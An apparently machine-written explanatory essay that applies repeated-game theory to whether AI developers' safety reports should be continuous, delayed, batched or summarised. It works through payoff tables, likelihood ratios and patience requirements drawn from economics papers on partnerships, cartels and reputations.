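# Can less frequent, bundled safety reports sustain more cooperation than continuous disclosure?

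## Safety promises as repeated dealings, and the case for prompt disclosure

Companies that build advanced AI systems make public promises about safety, such as testing each new model for dangerous capabilities, holding back a model that fails the tests, or telling the public about serious incidents. Keeping these promises takes money and time. Outsiders see little of the work, so they rely on later evidence from incident notices, audit results and compliance reports. Some of this evidence comes out within days, and some only on a quarterly or yearly schedule.

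Prompt disclosure can encourage an AI developer to keep its safety promises, because a developer that expects quick discovery has less to gain from breaking them. But game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows that faster disclosure helps cooperation under some conditions and hurts it under others. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) proved in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* that when the evidence is noisy and the interest rate is low, shortening the lag before accumulated information is released reduces the possibilities for cooperation. Their players are partners in an abstract joint venture, so applying the result to AI developers is an inference from the mathematics, not a finding about any company.

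This section considers one developer and one audience, meaning anyone who can reward or punish the developer: customers, investors, regulators, partners, rivals, and the public. Cooperation means that the developer keeps a costly safety promise and the audience keeps dealing with it on good terms. If the developer breaks the promise, the audience can withdraw its trust. Customers can leave, investors can ask for a higher return, and a regulator can send inspectors instead of taking the company's word.

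### Why repetition makes a promise worth keeping

Economists study long-run relationships of this kind as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice period after period and can base today's choice on what they know of the past. The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, uses a version with two partners who each choose effort or shirking. With the partners relabelled as a developer and its audience, the payoffs in one period look like this (the developer's comes first in each pair):

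| | Audience deals on good terms | Audience holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes care | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Developer cuts corners | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the two meet only once, the developer does better by cutting corners whatever the audience does. It gets 3 rather than 2 if the audience cooperates, and 0 rather than −1 if the audience doesn't. The audience faces the same payoffs, so both end up with 0, though each would get 2 if both cooperated. The dilemma fits the audience less naturally than the developer, but one example is a customer who relies on the developer's published safety work while giving the paid business to a cheaper rival.

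When dealings repeat, a developer that breaks a safety promise can lose future payoffs. How much those payoffs matter to the developer depends on its discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period. At δ = 0.9, a profit of 100 next year counts as 90 now, and a profit of 100 the year after counts as 81. A patient developer has a δ near 1. A developer that may soon run out of cash has a low δ, even if its founders say they are planning for the long term.

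The simplest way to use the future as a threat is a trigger strategy. In the harshest version, the grim trigger, the audience deals on good terms until the developer first fails to take care, then holds back forever. Suppose for now that the audience sees each lapse at the end of the period. A developer that cuts corners collects 3 once and 0 from then on, worth an average of 3(1 − δ) per period. A developer that keeps its promise collects 2 in every period. The promise is therefore worth keeping if 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/3. The two strategies then form an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by departing from it alone. The threat is also credible, since the audience has no reason to keep dealing with a developer that has stopped taking care.

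Wolitzky lists three requirements for any such arrangement: the players must be patient, they must have enough information to tie rewards and punishments to conduct, and they must be willing to carry out the punishments. Reporting schedules affect the second requirement.

### Noisy signals and the likelihood ratio

In practice the audience sees only signals of a developer's care, which are events that are more or less likely depending on how careful the developer is. Economists call this imperfect monitoring. For example, a chatbot might give a user working instructions for a crime. A careless developer will have more such incidents, but a careful one will have some too, because no safeguard stops everything.

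Suppose an incident that triggers the penalty occurs in 10% of periods when the developer takes care and in 40% when it cuts corners. The incident's likelihood ratio is then 40/10 = 4, meaning it is four times as likely when the developer is careless as when it is careful. An incident with a ratio of 1 would provide no evidence of carelessness. A power failure at a shared data centre has a ratio close to 1 because it affects careful and careless developers equally.

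With noise, the grim trigger does worse when players are more patient. In the partnership game with these probabilities, it gives each side an average payoff of about 1.05 when δ = 0.9 and only about 0.18 when δ = 0.99. An innocent incident eventually sets off the permanent breakdown, and patient players care about all the periods that follow it.

A more forgiving rule, which Wolitzky calls a tolerant grim trigger, does better. After each incident, the players draw a public lottery and carry on as before with probability φ. Suspending dealings for a fixed time instead works equally well. The best rule sets φ as high as possible without making carelessness profitable. This gives φ = 0.78 at δ = 0.9 and φ = 0.98 at δ = 0.99, with an average payoff of 1.67 in both cases. More patient players can be deterred by a rarer penalty, but they lose more from each penalty, and the two effects cancel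 exactly.

The payoff therefore falls 0.33 short of the ideal of 2, however patient the developers are. This loss is the incentive cost, which arises because careful developers are sometimes penalized on misleading evidence. Wolitzky derives it from the signal probabilities alone. In this game, where the gain from one period of corner-cutting is 1, it equals 1/(L − 1), where L is the likelihood ratio. At L = 4 the loss is one third, and at L = 2 it is 1, half the ideal payoff. If careful conduct never produced an incident, the loss would be zero, because no careful developer would be penalized by mistake.

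The formula applies to strongly symmetric equilibria, in which both sides take the same action after every public history, so a penalty destroys value for both. A fine that one side pays the other only transfers value. Wolitzky shows that fines can avoid the loss altogether when there are separate signals about each player. Withdrawing trust mostly destroys value, because the developer loses the contract and the customer loses the product.

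### Five meanings of "less frequent"

People who argue for less frequent safety reporting can mean at least five things, which have different consequences in the theory. Suppose a developer logs every case in which a user gets past its model's safeguards.

- The developer changes its conduct less often. It sets the safeguards each January and leaves them alone until the next.
- The developer collects evidence less often. It attacks its own safeguards in a test once a quarter rather than once a week, and the tests it skips leave no record.
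- The developer releases evidence later. It publishes every incident exactly ninety days after the event, one at a time.
- The developer releases evidence in batches. On 31 March it publishes the whole log since 1 January, every entry with its date and details.
- The developer summarises. On 31 March it publishes the statement that there were eleven incidents, two of them serious, and keeps the log to itself.

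A typical annual report would hold evidence back, release a year's worth on one date, and condense it to a few pages. Because the report would combine these practices, it is easy to use an argument for one to defend another.

The theorem concerns when information is released. Pearce and colleagues distinguish the interest rate, the period over which the players hold their actions fixed, and the lag before accumulated information reaches them. With a longer lag, evidence still accumulates at the same rate, and all of it is eventually released. A developer that wants to test less often, or to publish totals instead of individual entries, would therefore need a different argument.

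### Perfect evidence: why a long lag destroys cooperation

The case for prompt disclosure is clearest when evidence never misleads. Suppose a report reveals exactly what the developer did, but up to t years late. Let π be what the developer earns per year from cooperation, and g the extra it would earn per year by cheating while the audience still trusts it. Let r be the yearly interest rate, compounded continuously, so one unit of payoff s years from now is worth e^(−rs) today.

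A developer that begins to cheat today enjoys the extra g for t years, until the report comes out. In today's money that is worth g(1 − e^(−rt))/r. From then on it loses π a year for ever, which is worth πe^(−rt)/r today. Cheating does not pay as long as the loss is larger:

πe^(−rt) > g(1 − e^(−rt)), which rearranges to rt < ln(1 + π/g).

If π = 1, g = 9 and r = 10% a year, the right-hand side is ln(10/9), about 0.105, so the longest lag that can sustain cooperation is 1.05 years, or between twelve and thirteen months. With annual reports, a developer that cheated from the day after publication would gain 8.6 and lose 9.0, so it keeps its promise. With a report every fifteen months, it would gain 10.6 and lose 8.8, so it cheats and cooperation ends completely.

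A gain of nine times the value of the relationship is a severe temptation. Milder ones leave far more room, as the longest tolerable lag for π = 1 shows:

| Extra gain from cheating (g) | Longest lag at r = 10% | Longest lag at r = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 years | 3.5 years |
| 3 | 2.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 9 | 12.6 months | 6.3 months |
| 99 | 37 days | 18 days |

This calculation gives the same result whether the developer publishes each event after a delay of t or publishes everything at intervals of t. With fixed publication dates, the developer is most tempted to start cheating just after one of them, when it has the full t before the next.

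The interest rate and the lag enter the condition only as their product, rt, so halving the lag has the same effect as halving the interest rate. This is why Pearce and colleagues can state that a lower interest rate, a shorter period of fixed conduct, and a shorter reporting lag are all equivalent when monitoring is perfect. Each brings the punishment closer to the offence in discounted terms.

The interest rate here should cover every reason to care less about the future, including the chance that the relationship ends for unrelated reasons. If that happens at a steady rate of 0.5 a year (about a 39% chance within twelve months), adding it to the 10% raises r to 0.6 and cuts the longest lag in the example from more than a year to 64 days. Applying this to AI is again an inference, but a developer that expects a rival's next model to take its customers anyway has little to fear from a report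 that is months away.

Once the reporting interval is below the threshold, shortening it further does not increase cooperation or the developer's earnings. With g = 9 and r = 10%, for example, monthly and annual reports both support full cooperation, and the developer earns the same π under each. Because evidence never misleads, careful developers never suffer the penalty, so its timing does not affect their earnings. Monthly reports would still give a margin of safety to an audience unsure of g or r, as any real audience would be.

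### Kandori's theorem: better signals support more

Economists who study cartels have long generally held that people keep an agreement better when they can watch one another closely. Cartels are bad for the public, but their members face the same problem as the developer because each gains by secretly breaking the deal. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, trace this view to George Stigler's 1964 work and find it in textbooks and official policy. The 2010 US merger guidelines, which they quote, treat a market as more open to collusion if rivals can observe a firm's moves "promptly and confidently".

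Promptness and confidence require separate theorems. The perfect-evidence calculation addresses promptness but assumes confidence. *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Kandori, 1992) provides the standard result on confidence, proving that the set of equilibrium payoffs expands when the quality of the signal improves in Blackwell's sense.

Around 1950, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for every possible purpose. Source A is better than source B in this sense if B is a garbling of A, meaning that someone who knew only A's results could produce B's by adding random noise. If an outside auditor gives the developer a pass or a fail, and a clerk copying the result into a public register writes the wrong word one time in ten, the register is a garbling of the auditor's notes. Nobody could recover the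 notes from the register. If the matrix P lists the probability of each signal under each kind of conduct, the garbled version has probabilities P′ = PQ, where Q lists the clerk's chances of writing each word given each true result. For many pairs of sources, neither is a garbling of the other, and Blackwell's criterion does not rank them.

The clerk's errors lower the best payoff in the partnership game and make cooperation harder to sustain. Suppose the auditor fails a careful developer 10% of the time and a careless one 40% of the time, the same rates as for the incidents earlier. In the register, those rates become 18% and 42%. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2.33, and the incentive cost rises from 0.33 to 0.75, which lowers the best average payoff from 1.67 to 1.25. Cooperation also requires more patience, with the minimum δ rising from 0.67 to 0.77.

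Kandori's theorem generalises this from one game and one kind of equilibrium to the whole set of payoffs that equilibria can reach. In Wolitzky's sketch of the proof, players who have the auditor's notes can copy any equilibrium that works with the register. After each true result, they give the developer the average of the future payoffs that the clerk's random errors would have led to. Whatever the developer does, its expected future payoff is the same as under the register, so its incentives are the same too. Any payoff achievable with the worse signal is therefore achievable with the better one. The proof works only if an average of attainable payoffs is itself attainable, which a public lottery guarantees. Sugaya and Wolitzky explain the intuition: players who receive precise signals can always agree to act on a "noised-up" version of them.

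The theorem counts against the developer for two of the five meanings of "less frequent", summarising the log and skipping tests. A total is a garbling of the log entries it adds up, so summarising them without changing the publication date cannot enlarge what the two sides can sustain. The same holds for a skipped test, because it leaves a blank, which is a garbling of any result. Neither conclusion accounts for the cost of reporting and testing, because Kandori's comparison omits it.

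### What the theorem holds fixed

The comparison changes only the precision of the signal, holding fixed the players' available choices, the discount factor and expected payoffs. Kim and Obara (2025), in *Asymptotic value of monitoring structures in stochastic games*, point out that in Kandori's setting a player's realised payoff can depend on the signal, so realised payoffs need adjusting when its precision changes to keep expected payoffs the same. Everyone sees the same signals, and under both the better and the worse monitoring, the signal about each period's conduct arrives at the end of that period.

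Some of these restrictions matter a good deal for AI. Kandori's players face the same game in every period, but AI developers work in changing circumstances, since the temptation to skip a test depends on how close the nearest rival is. Kim and Obara report that Kandori's result can fail when circumstances change over time. They cite a counterexample from an earlier paper by Kim, in which more informative monitoring does not enlarge the set of payoffs at a given discount factor. They recover the result for sufficiently patient players, in the limit as the discount factor δ approaches 1.

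Their extension also ranks some pairs of sources that Blackwell's criterion leaves unranked, including one pair that differs in frequency. One source gives a crude signal every period, and the other gives a strictly better signal only occasionally, at random. At a fixed level of patience, the rare signal may support less cooperation. Very patient players can ignore the periods without a signal and wait for the better evidence, so in the limit they can sustain at least as much cooperation with it as with the crude signal. For AI, this would favour an occasional thorough audit over a weekly checklist, provided that the developer cares enough about the distant future. But the result is still about which evidence exists, and it assumes that each piece reaches the players as soon as it is produced.

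The restriction to public signals is serious too. Sugaya and Wolitzky argue that the intuition behind Kandori's result no longer holds when each party receives its own private signals, because nobody can force a firm to act on a less precise version of what it privately knows. They point to European cartels that hid data from their own members. In the graphite cartel, the firms passed round a calculator and each secretly entered its sales, so that they saw only the total. They would have had no reason to do this if they had believed that more transparency always helps.

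The theorem does not settle the question of timing because the arrival dates are fixed. Under monthly publication, a result arrives at the end of January and of February, while a full quarterly log provides only a blank, which is a garbling of that result. On 31 March the log provides all three months of evidence, and adding noise to March's result alone could not reproduce the entries for January and February. So neither schedule is a garbling of the other on every date, although both have delivered the same information by 31 March.

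Kandori's proof does not extend to this case, because the developer reads the monthly results too. An audience with monthly results could agree to ignore them until the end of the quarter and then act on all three, as it would under a quarterly schedule. But by February the developer knows how January turned out and can use that to choose how careful to be, whatever the audience has agreed to ignore. In Kandori's proof, the blurring of a signal and the reaction to it happen at the same moment, so nobody makes a decision in between, whereas here the developer has two months of decisions to make. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the 1991 result in the same way, saying that a delay in the arrival of information can reduce the players' scope for profitable deviations.

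## Why releasing noisy evidence in batches can support more cooperation

When evidence is noisy, careful developers sometimes suffer penalties they don't deserve, and batched reports can make those penalties rarer. Pearce and colleagues prove this for two partners who judge each other's conduct from a single stream of noisy results. The worked example below extends the result to a developer and its audience, which is again an inference.

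Suppose an outside auditor tests the developer's safeguards once a month and seals the result until the publication date. A careful developer fails 10% of these tests and a careless one fails 20%, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of L = 2. Each side earns π = 1 a month while they cooperate and 0 once the relationship breaks down. The developer can earn an extra g = 0.5 in any month by cutting corners.

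In the 1991 paper, both partners face this temptation, and a lapse by either makes a failure more likely. The formula for the loss also applies when only one side is tempted. *Reputation and Information Lag* (Obara and Bhaskar, 2019) derives it for a firm that can secretly lower its effort and a series of customers who decide whether to buy.

### The cost of penalising careful developers

If a result is published every month, an audience following the tolerant grim trigger described earlier breaks off dealings for good with probability α after each failure.

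Let c be the amount a careful developer expects to lose each month to such penalties. A developer that cuts corners this month is L times as likely to fail the test, so it expects to lose Lc. Cutting corners doesn't pay if the difference, (L − 1)c, is at least as large as the gain g. The smallest c that deters it is therefore g/(L − 1), which extends the earlier incentive cost of 1/(L − 1) to any gain g. The best symmetric payoff is

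v = π − g/(L − 1).

In the example, the second term is 0.5/(2 − 1) = 0.5, so each side earns 0.5 a month, half the value of cooperation.

The same formula follows from two equations. Let p and q be the failure probabilities under careful and careless conduct, and δ the discount factor from one month to the next. If the developer always takes care, the average payoff satisfies

v = (1 − δ)π + δ(1 − pα)v,

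because the relationship survives each month with probability 1 − pα. Cutting corners for one month does not pay if

(1 − δ)g ≤ δ(q − p)αv.

The left side is the gain, and the right side is the extra risk of losing the relationship. The best rule uses the smallest α that satisfies this condition, so the two sides are equal. Substituting that equality into the first equation removes α and δ and gives v = π − g/(L − 1).

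At δ = 0.99, for instance, the audience has to end the relationship after about 10% of failures. A careful developer then has about a 1% chance of losing the relationship each month, and a careless one has about a 2% chance.

In equilibrium, the audience knows that the developer has taken care and that every breakdown therefore punishes an innocent party. It must still carry out the threat, because otherwise the developer would have no reason to take care. The term g/(L − 1) is the payoff lost to these punishments. It depends on how well the test separates careful from careless conduct, not on how often failures occur. Failure rates of 1% and 2% would produce the same loss of 0.5 as rates of 10% and 20%, although the parties would need more patience.

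### One threat for a whole batch

Now suppose the auditor still tests every month but releases the results only every t months, all at once. Until then, nobody knows any of the results, and the two sides keep cooperating. The audience ends the relationship only if every month in the batch shows a failure, and even then only with probability α.

With four-month batches, a careful developer fails all four tests with probability 0.1⁴, or once in 10,000 reports. Cutting corners in any one month doubles that probability. The threat of a single penalty for failing all four tests can therefore deter a lapse in any month, so the audience doesn't need a separate penalty for each.

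Let c now be what a careful developer expects to lose per report. One careless month raises the expected loss to Lc, so by the same reasoning as before, c must be g/(L − 1), or 0.5 in the example. But the parties bear this loss once every four months instead of every month, so it averages 0.125 a month, and the average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.875.

A developer might hope that if it is going to cheat at all, it may as well cheat all the time. Under this rule, further lapses become steadily less attractive, because each one doubles a probability that earlier lapses have already raised. The figures below ignore discounting within the batch:

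| Careless months out of four | Chance of four failures | Gain from cheating | Extra expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 in 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 in 10,000 | 2.0 | 7.5 |

A penalty just large enough to deter one careless month is therefore more than enough to deter two, three or four. Economists would call the threat a reusable punishment, because adding months to the batch lets it deter more lapses without increasing the expected loss from punishment.

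With discounting, the two equations become

v = (1 − δᵗ)π + δᵗ(1 − αpᵗ)v

and

(1 − δ)g ≤ δᵗαpᵗ⁻¹(q − p)v.

The second condition covers a lapse in the first month, which is the most tempting because the gain comes longest before the penalty. Setting its two sides equal and substituting gives

v = π − [(1 − δ)/(1 − δᵗ)] · g/(L − 1).

As δ approaches 1, the fraction in square brackets approaches 1/t, so the incentive cost for very patient parties approaches (1/t) · g/(L − 1), which shrinks towards zero as the batch grows. This is essentially Proposition 6 in the paper by Pearce and colleagues.

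When the parties are patient enough, no other rule for reading the same reports does better than the all-failures rule. To deter a lapse in January alone, the audience has to penalise some set of reports that becomes more likely after a lapse in January. No set of reports becomes more than L times as likely, so the expected loss per report can't fall below g/(L − 1), even if the audience ignores the other months. The all-failures rule reaches this minimum and also deters lapses in the other months without adding to that loss. Obara and Bhaskar credit Kobayashi and Ohta (2012), *Optimal collusion under imperfect monitoring in multimarket contact*, with a formal proof that the rule is optimal for each batch length.

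Kobayashi and Ohta study two firms that collude in several markets at once. They show that under the best symmetric arrangement, the total loss from noisy evidence is no larger than the loss in the one market where cheating is most tempting. With the numbers above, four identical markets would lose 0.5 in total, or 0.125 each, the same as in a four-month batch. A threat can be reused across markets just as it can across months, which suggests that the benefit of batching comes from pooling the evidence rather than from the wait.

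A single threat can cover two periods even when results come out one at a time. In one of Obara and Bhaskar's examples, the public learns each product's quality one period late. After a bad result, customers keep buying until they see the next one. If the next result is good, a new round starts. If it is also bad, a lottery determines whether to begin a punishment or treat the current period as the first of a new round. The threat that deters a lapse in the first period also deters one in the second, when the firm is a period closer to the penalty. The loss falls to g/[(L − 1)(1 + δ)], the same as for a two-period batch.

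### Why the audience has to change its trigger

Batching reduces the loss from noisy evidence only if the audience also becomes slower to punish. Suppose results come out every two months, but the audience may stop cooperating after any report that contains a failure. A careful developer has a 19% chance of at least one failure in two months. One careless month raises this to 28%, and two raise it to 36%.

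Under this rule, the second lapse adds less risk than the first, so cheating in both months is the hardest to deter. It brings a gain of 1 and raises the risk of a penalty by 17 percentage points, so the penalty must be 1/0.17, or about 5.9. A careful developer still suffers it with probability 0.19. The expected loss is 1.12 per report, or 0.56 a month, which leaves a payoff of 0.44, so the two sides would do worse than with monthly reports.

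If the audience stops cooperating only after two failures out of two, the payoff is about 0.75. So an argument for less frequent reporting also has to address how the audience will read the reports. If customers and journalists react to the worst item in a quarterly report as they would to a separate notice, the calculation gives no reason to expect a benefit from bundling.

The all-failures rule also works only if errors are independent from month to month. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a flaw in the test makes the developer fail in all four months, however careful it is. Four failures then occur in about 1.01% of careful batches and 1.02% of batches with one careless month. Four failures are therefore almost no evidence of carelessness, and using them to deter a lapse would mean losing about 51 per report, when four months of full cooperation are worth only 4. A 1% chance of a flawed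 test in any one month would raise the loss under monthly reporting only from 0.50 to 0.55. An audience that suspected a common cause of failures would need a different trigger for its batches.

### When monthly reports allow no cooperation at all

In the first example, batching makes an existing relationship more valuable. When the temptation is stronger, batching can determine whether there is any cooperation at all. The next example keeps π = 1 and the failure rates of 10% and 20%, but raises the gain from a careless month to g = 2.

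With monthly reports, the incentive cost is 2/(2 − 1) = 2, twice what cooperation is worth. Punishments harsh enough to deter carelessness would fall on careful developers so often that the relationship would have negative value. The two sides therefore can't do better than not cooperating, however patient they are.

Reports every two months don't help either. The loss is then 2/(1 + δ), which is above 1 because δ is below 1. With three-month batches, the loss for very patient parties falls to two thirds, leaving a payoff of 0.33. Their payoff rises to 0.5 with four-month batches and 0.8 with ten-month batches. In the 1988 working-paper version, Pearce and colleagues write that reducing the frequency of reporting "can greatly enhance" efficiency when interest rates are low, and this example is an extreme case.

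If evidence were perfect, waiting longer between reports could only weaken the threat of penalties by delaying them. When evidence is noisy, waiting longer also prevents some mistaken penalties, and for very patient parties this benefit outweighs the weaker threat.

### The price in patience

Batching makes mistaken penalties rarer because it makes all penalties rarer, including those for cheating. In the four-month example, one careless month raises the risk of breakdown by only 1 in 10,000. To offset the 0.5 gained from a careless month, the relationship must have a present value of at least 5,000, or 5,000 months of full profit. Under monthly reporting, a careless month raises the risk by 1 in 10, so the relationship has to be worth only 5.

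Pearce and colleagues express this limit in their equation (10). The probability α can't exceed 1, since the audience can do no more than break off every time all the tests fail. Setting α = 1 in the condition for a lapse gives the lowest discount factor at which the rule works:

(1 − δ)g ≤ δᵗpᵗ⁻¹(q − p)v.

The table shows the results for π = 1 and g = 0.5. The last two columns convert the lowest discount factor into the highest continuously compounded yearly interest rate that the parties could have if one period were a month or a day.

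| Periods per report | Payoff for very patient parties | What the relationship must be worth | Lowest δ | Highest yearly rate, monthly periods | Highest yearly rate, daily periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.909 | 114% | 3,479% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 50 | 0.985 | 17.6% | 534% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 500 | 0.9983 | 2.0% | 61% |
| 4 | 0.875 | 5,000 | 0.99983 | 0.21% | 6.4% |

For each extra period, the relationship must be ten times as valuable, because a careful developer fails one test in ten. Each extra period also adds less to the payoff. Moving from one period to two adds 0.25, while moving from three to four adds only about 0.04.

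With monthly tests, four-month batches require parties who discount the future by about 0.2 percent a year. Few companies or investors are that patient. Two-month batches require much less patience and bring two thirds of the improvement that four-month batches would.

The daily column describes a different kind of developer, although it looks more realistic. The calculation keeps the failure rates at 10% and 20% per period, regardless of the period's length, so a careful developer would have about 36 failures a year with daily tests and about one with monthly tests. Daily periods allow longer batches because evidence arises thirty times as fast.

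Dividing a month into thirty daily periods does not by itself create more evidence. In the 1988 version of their paper, Pearce and colleagues report that if each period's result is released at the end of that period, shortening the periods can destroy all incentives to cooperate. Shorter periods make the parties more patient from one period to the next, but each result also gives them very little information.

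The four-failure threat would also very rarely be carried out. Even if the audience always breaks off after four failures, this would happen to a careful developer about once in 40,000 months, or 3,300 years, with monthly tests, and about once in 110 years with daily tests. Players in the model know the failure rates exactly and believe the threat without ever seeing anyone carry it out. Real developers and customers would have no experience from which to learn the failure rates or whether to believe the threat.

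### Why the best delay is finite

For any given level of patience, there is a limit to how long a batch should be. Under the all-failures rule, exceeding it eliminates the gain from batching altogether. With monthly tests and an interest rate of 10% a year, two-month batches work and give a payoff of about 0.75. Three-month batches work only if the rate is 2.0% or less. At 10%, even certain breakdown after three failures would not deter the developer from cutting corners. At the 60% rate from the earlier example, which allowed for the relationship ending for unrelated reasons, only monthly reports work.

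Less patient parties can use a somewhat longer batch if the penalty is less rare. Suppose the audience breaks off after at least three failures out of four, rather than only after four. A careful developer then triggers the penalty in 0.37% of reports instead of 0.01%, and one careless month raises the figure to 0.64%. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.7, which lowers the payoff for very patient parties from 0.875 to 0.83. But with monthly tests, this rule works at interest rates of up to 5.3% a year, compared with 0.21% for the four-failure rule. At 5%, it beats the two-month batch.

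Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives*, describe the general version, which economists call a review strategy. The players hold their conduct fixed for many periods, count the good results, and apply a penalty if the count falls below a cutoff. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, puts the longest workable review at roughly 1/(1 − δ) periods. That is about ten years at an annual interest rate of 10%, and about twenty months at 60%. Beyond this point, discounting quickly reduces the value of any reward or punishment at the end.

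Long reviews also make each month matter less. In a ten-year review with monthly tests, a careful developer can expect 12 failures, give or take about 3.3 by chance. One careless month raises the expected number to 12.1. That month is unlikely to decide whether the count crosses the cutoff, so the penalty for crossing it has to be large.

Whatever the cutoff, noisy evidence can't support care throughout a longer batch than perfect evidence can, so the earlier condition rt < ln(1 + π/g) still applies. With π = 1, g = 0.5 and an interest rate of 10%, this condition limits the batch to about eleven years.

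### The premises of the argument

The argument for batching depends on all of the following premises. Anyone applying it to a particular AI developer would have to establish each one separately.

1. The evidence is noisy, with errors that are independent from one period to the next. If careful developers never failed a test, there would be no mistaken penalties for batching to reduce. The possible saving is also small when the evidence is good. With a likelihood ratio of 11, moving from monthly reports to four-month batches would raise the payoff in the first example by less than 0.04, compared with 0.375 at a ratio of 2.

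2. Penalties destroy value for both sides. Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2025 paper shows how much depends on this. They compare games in which everyone sees each result with games in which only a mediator does. If the results can show which player lapsed, penalties can transfer future value instead of destroying it, and patient players then gain little from keeping the results hidden. In games with a finite number of actions, the loss with open results shrinks in proportion to √(1 − δ) as δ approaches 1. Hiding the results can improve on this at most by a factor that grows like √(−ln(1 − δ)), which is 2.1 at δ = 0.99 and still only 3.0 at δ = 0.9999. Pooling the evidence makes it more precise, but it also calls for larger rewards and punishments, which leave less room for transfers, and the two effects nearly cancel. Sugaya and Wolitzky count the 1991 partnership as an exception, because its results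 do not show which partner lapsed. A failed safety test does point to the developer, so for AI this premise depends on whether the penalty is lost business or a payment to the people affected.

3. Nobody sees the evidence early, including the developer. After a pass in January, a developer that knew the result would also know that the all-failures rule could no longer punish it for the rest of the batch.

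4. The audience can wait. It has to keep dealing on good terms until the publication date, without leaving because it has heard nothing and without acting on rumours. A customer with a yearly contract may be able to do this more easily than one that chooses a supplier every week.

5. The parties are patient. In the first example, a relationship worth fifty months of profit is enough for two-month batches, but one worth five hundred is necessary for three. An AI developer that expects rivals to take its customers soon may not meet even the lower requirement.

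6. Waiting does not itself increase the harm. In the model a failed test is only a piece of evidence, and nothing gets worse while it stays in the envelope. Real failures may be security flaws that someone can exploit until users hear of them. In a four-month batch a failure stays hidden for an average of 1.5 months longer than under monthly reporting. A careful developer has 0.1 failures a month, so if each hidden failure costs each side h a month, the delay costs each of them about 0.15h. Batching gains 0.375 a month in the first example, so, leaving aside any effect on incentives, the delay cancels the whole benefit once h exceeds 2.5 months of profit.

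## Delay, batching and summarising when one firm faces many customers

Most of an AI developer's customers can leave at any time. They buy access to a model if it seems worth the price that month, and they may be gone before the next safety report. The developer stays and has to convince later customers that it will keep its promises. The 1991 theorem covers two lasting partners who can both cheat. The case of one firm selling to a stream of customers is a closer match for most of a developer's audience, though a regulator or a large cloud partner may stay as long as the developer does.

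Obara and Bhaskar model one firm facing many customers to study how the lag before evidence becomes public affects the firm's incentive to take care. In their model, evidence comes out late but one piece at a time, whereas in the model by Pearce and colleagues it comes out in batches. Economists who study online ratings have also looked at summaries. Comparing these models helps to show whether delay, batching or summarising produces the gain, but none of them is about AI developers, so applying them to AI is again an inference.

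### Why customers differ from partners

In each period of Obara and Bhaskar's model, the firm secretly chooses high or low effort and one customer decides whether to buy. The firm's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | Customer buys | Customer stays away |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 1, 1 | −G, 0 |
| Low effort | 1 + G, −T | 0, 0 |

G is what the firm saves by making less effort, and T is a customer's average loss from buying a carelessly made product. The firm always earns more in the short run by making low effort. The customer has no such temptation and buys if high effort seems likely.

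This makes it easier for customers to wait for a report. A customer who has heard nothing for months keeps buying because they expect the firm to take care, which makes buying their best choice. Punishing the firm requires no sacrifice either, because customers who expect low effort do better by staying away.

But noisy evidence is also more harmful in another way when customers are short-lived. Lasting partners can sometimes shift future value from one to the other instead of destroying it, whereas a customer who has left can't collect better terms next year. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) gives an example in which a firm earns 2 per period if it always makes high effort and its customers trust it. If customers see only noisy results, the firm can't average more than 2 − (1 − a)/(a − b), where a and b are the chances of a good result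 under high and low effort. With failure rates of 10% and 40%, the limit is 1.67 however patient the firm is, the same as in the partnership game with those rates.

Patience can sustain more cooperation when all the players are long-lived. The folk theorem for repeated games states that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that each of them prefers to being punished, provided that their information is good enough. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2013), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, extend it to evidence that arrives after random lags. Their results cover nearly perfect signals, as well as noisy public signals when the players can also talk to one another after each period. Under these conditions, very patient long-lived players can come close to full cooperation whether evidence is prompt or late. A firm with short-lived customers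 can't rely on patience alone, so the timing of evidence matters more to it.

### The formula for delayed evidence

For a sufficiently patient firm, Obara and Bhaskar find that the best average payoff is

v = 1 − [1/(1 + E)] · G/(q/p − 1),

as long as this is positive. The symbols have the following meanings:

- v is the firm's average payoff per period, where 1 is what it earns if it always takes care and customers always buy.
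- G is the extra profit from one period of low effort.
- p and q are the chances of a bad result under high and low effort, so q/p is the likelihood ratio.
- E is the expected discounted wait for the first public signal. If W extra periods pass before that signal appears, the discounted wait is δ + δ² + … + δ^W, and E is the average of this sum. It is zero when each result comes out at the end of its own period.

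The formula divides the relationship into rounds, each ending when its first result becomes public. If only the first period of a round offers a temptation, a careful firm must still expect to lose at least G/(q/p − 1) per round to mistaken penalties, by the reasoning used for batches. A round lasts 1 + E periods in discounted terms, so the loss per period is the loss per round divided by 1 + E.

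This argument sets only a ceiling, because a real firm could also cheat later in the round. Obara and Bhaskar reach it by extending the earlier rule, in which customers punish only after two bad results in a row, to longer and random lags.

With p = 0.1, q = 0.2 and G = 0.5, the loss per round is 0.5. A very patient firm therefore gets 0.5 with no lag, 0.75 with a lag of one period and 0.875 with a lag of three. *Dynamic Games with Information Lag* (Bhaskar and Obara, 2010) had already reported that a lag often improves efficiency when monitoring is imperfect, but never when monitoring is perfect.

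A three-month lag gives the same payoff as a four-month batch. In general, a lag of N periods matches a batch of N + 1 periods, at any discount factor high enough for both to work. But the three-month lag hides every failed test for three extra months, while the four-month batch hides them for an average of 1.5. Batching therefore improves incentives as much as the lag does with half the average delay, which matters if hidden failures can hurt people.

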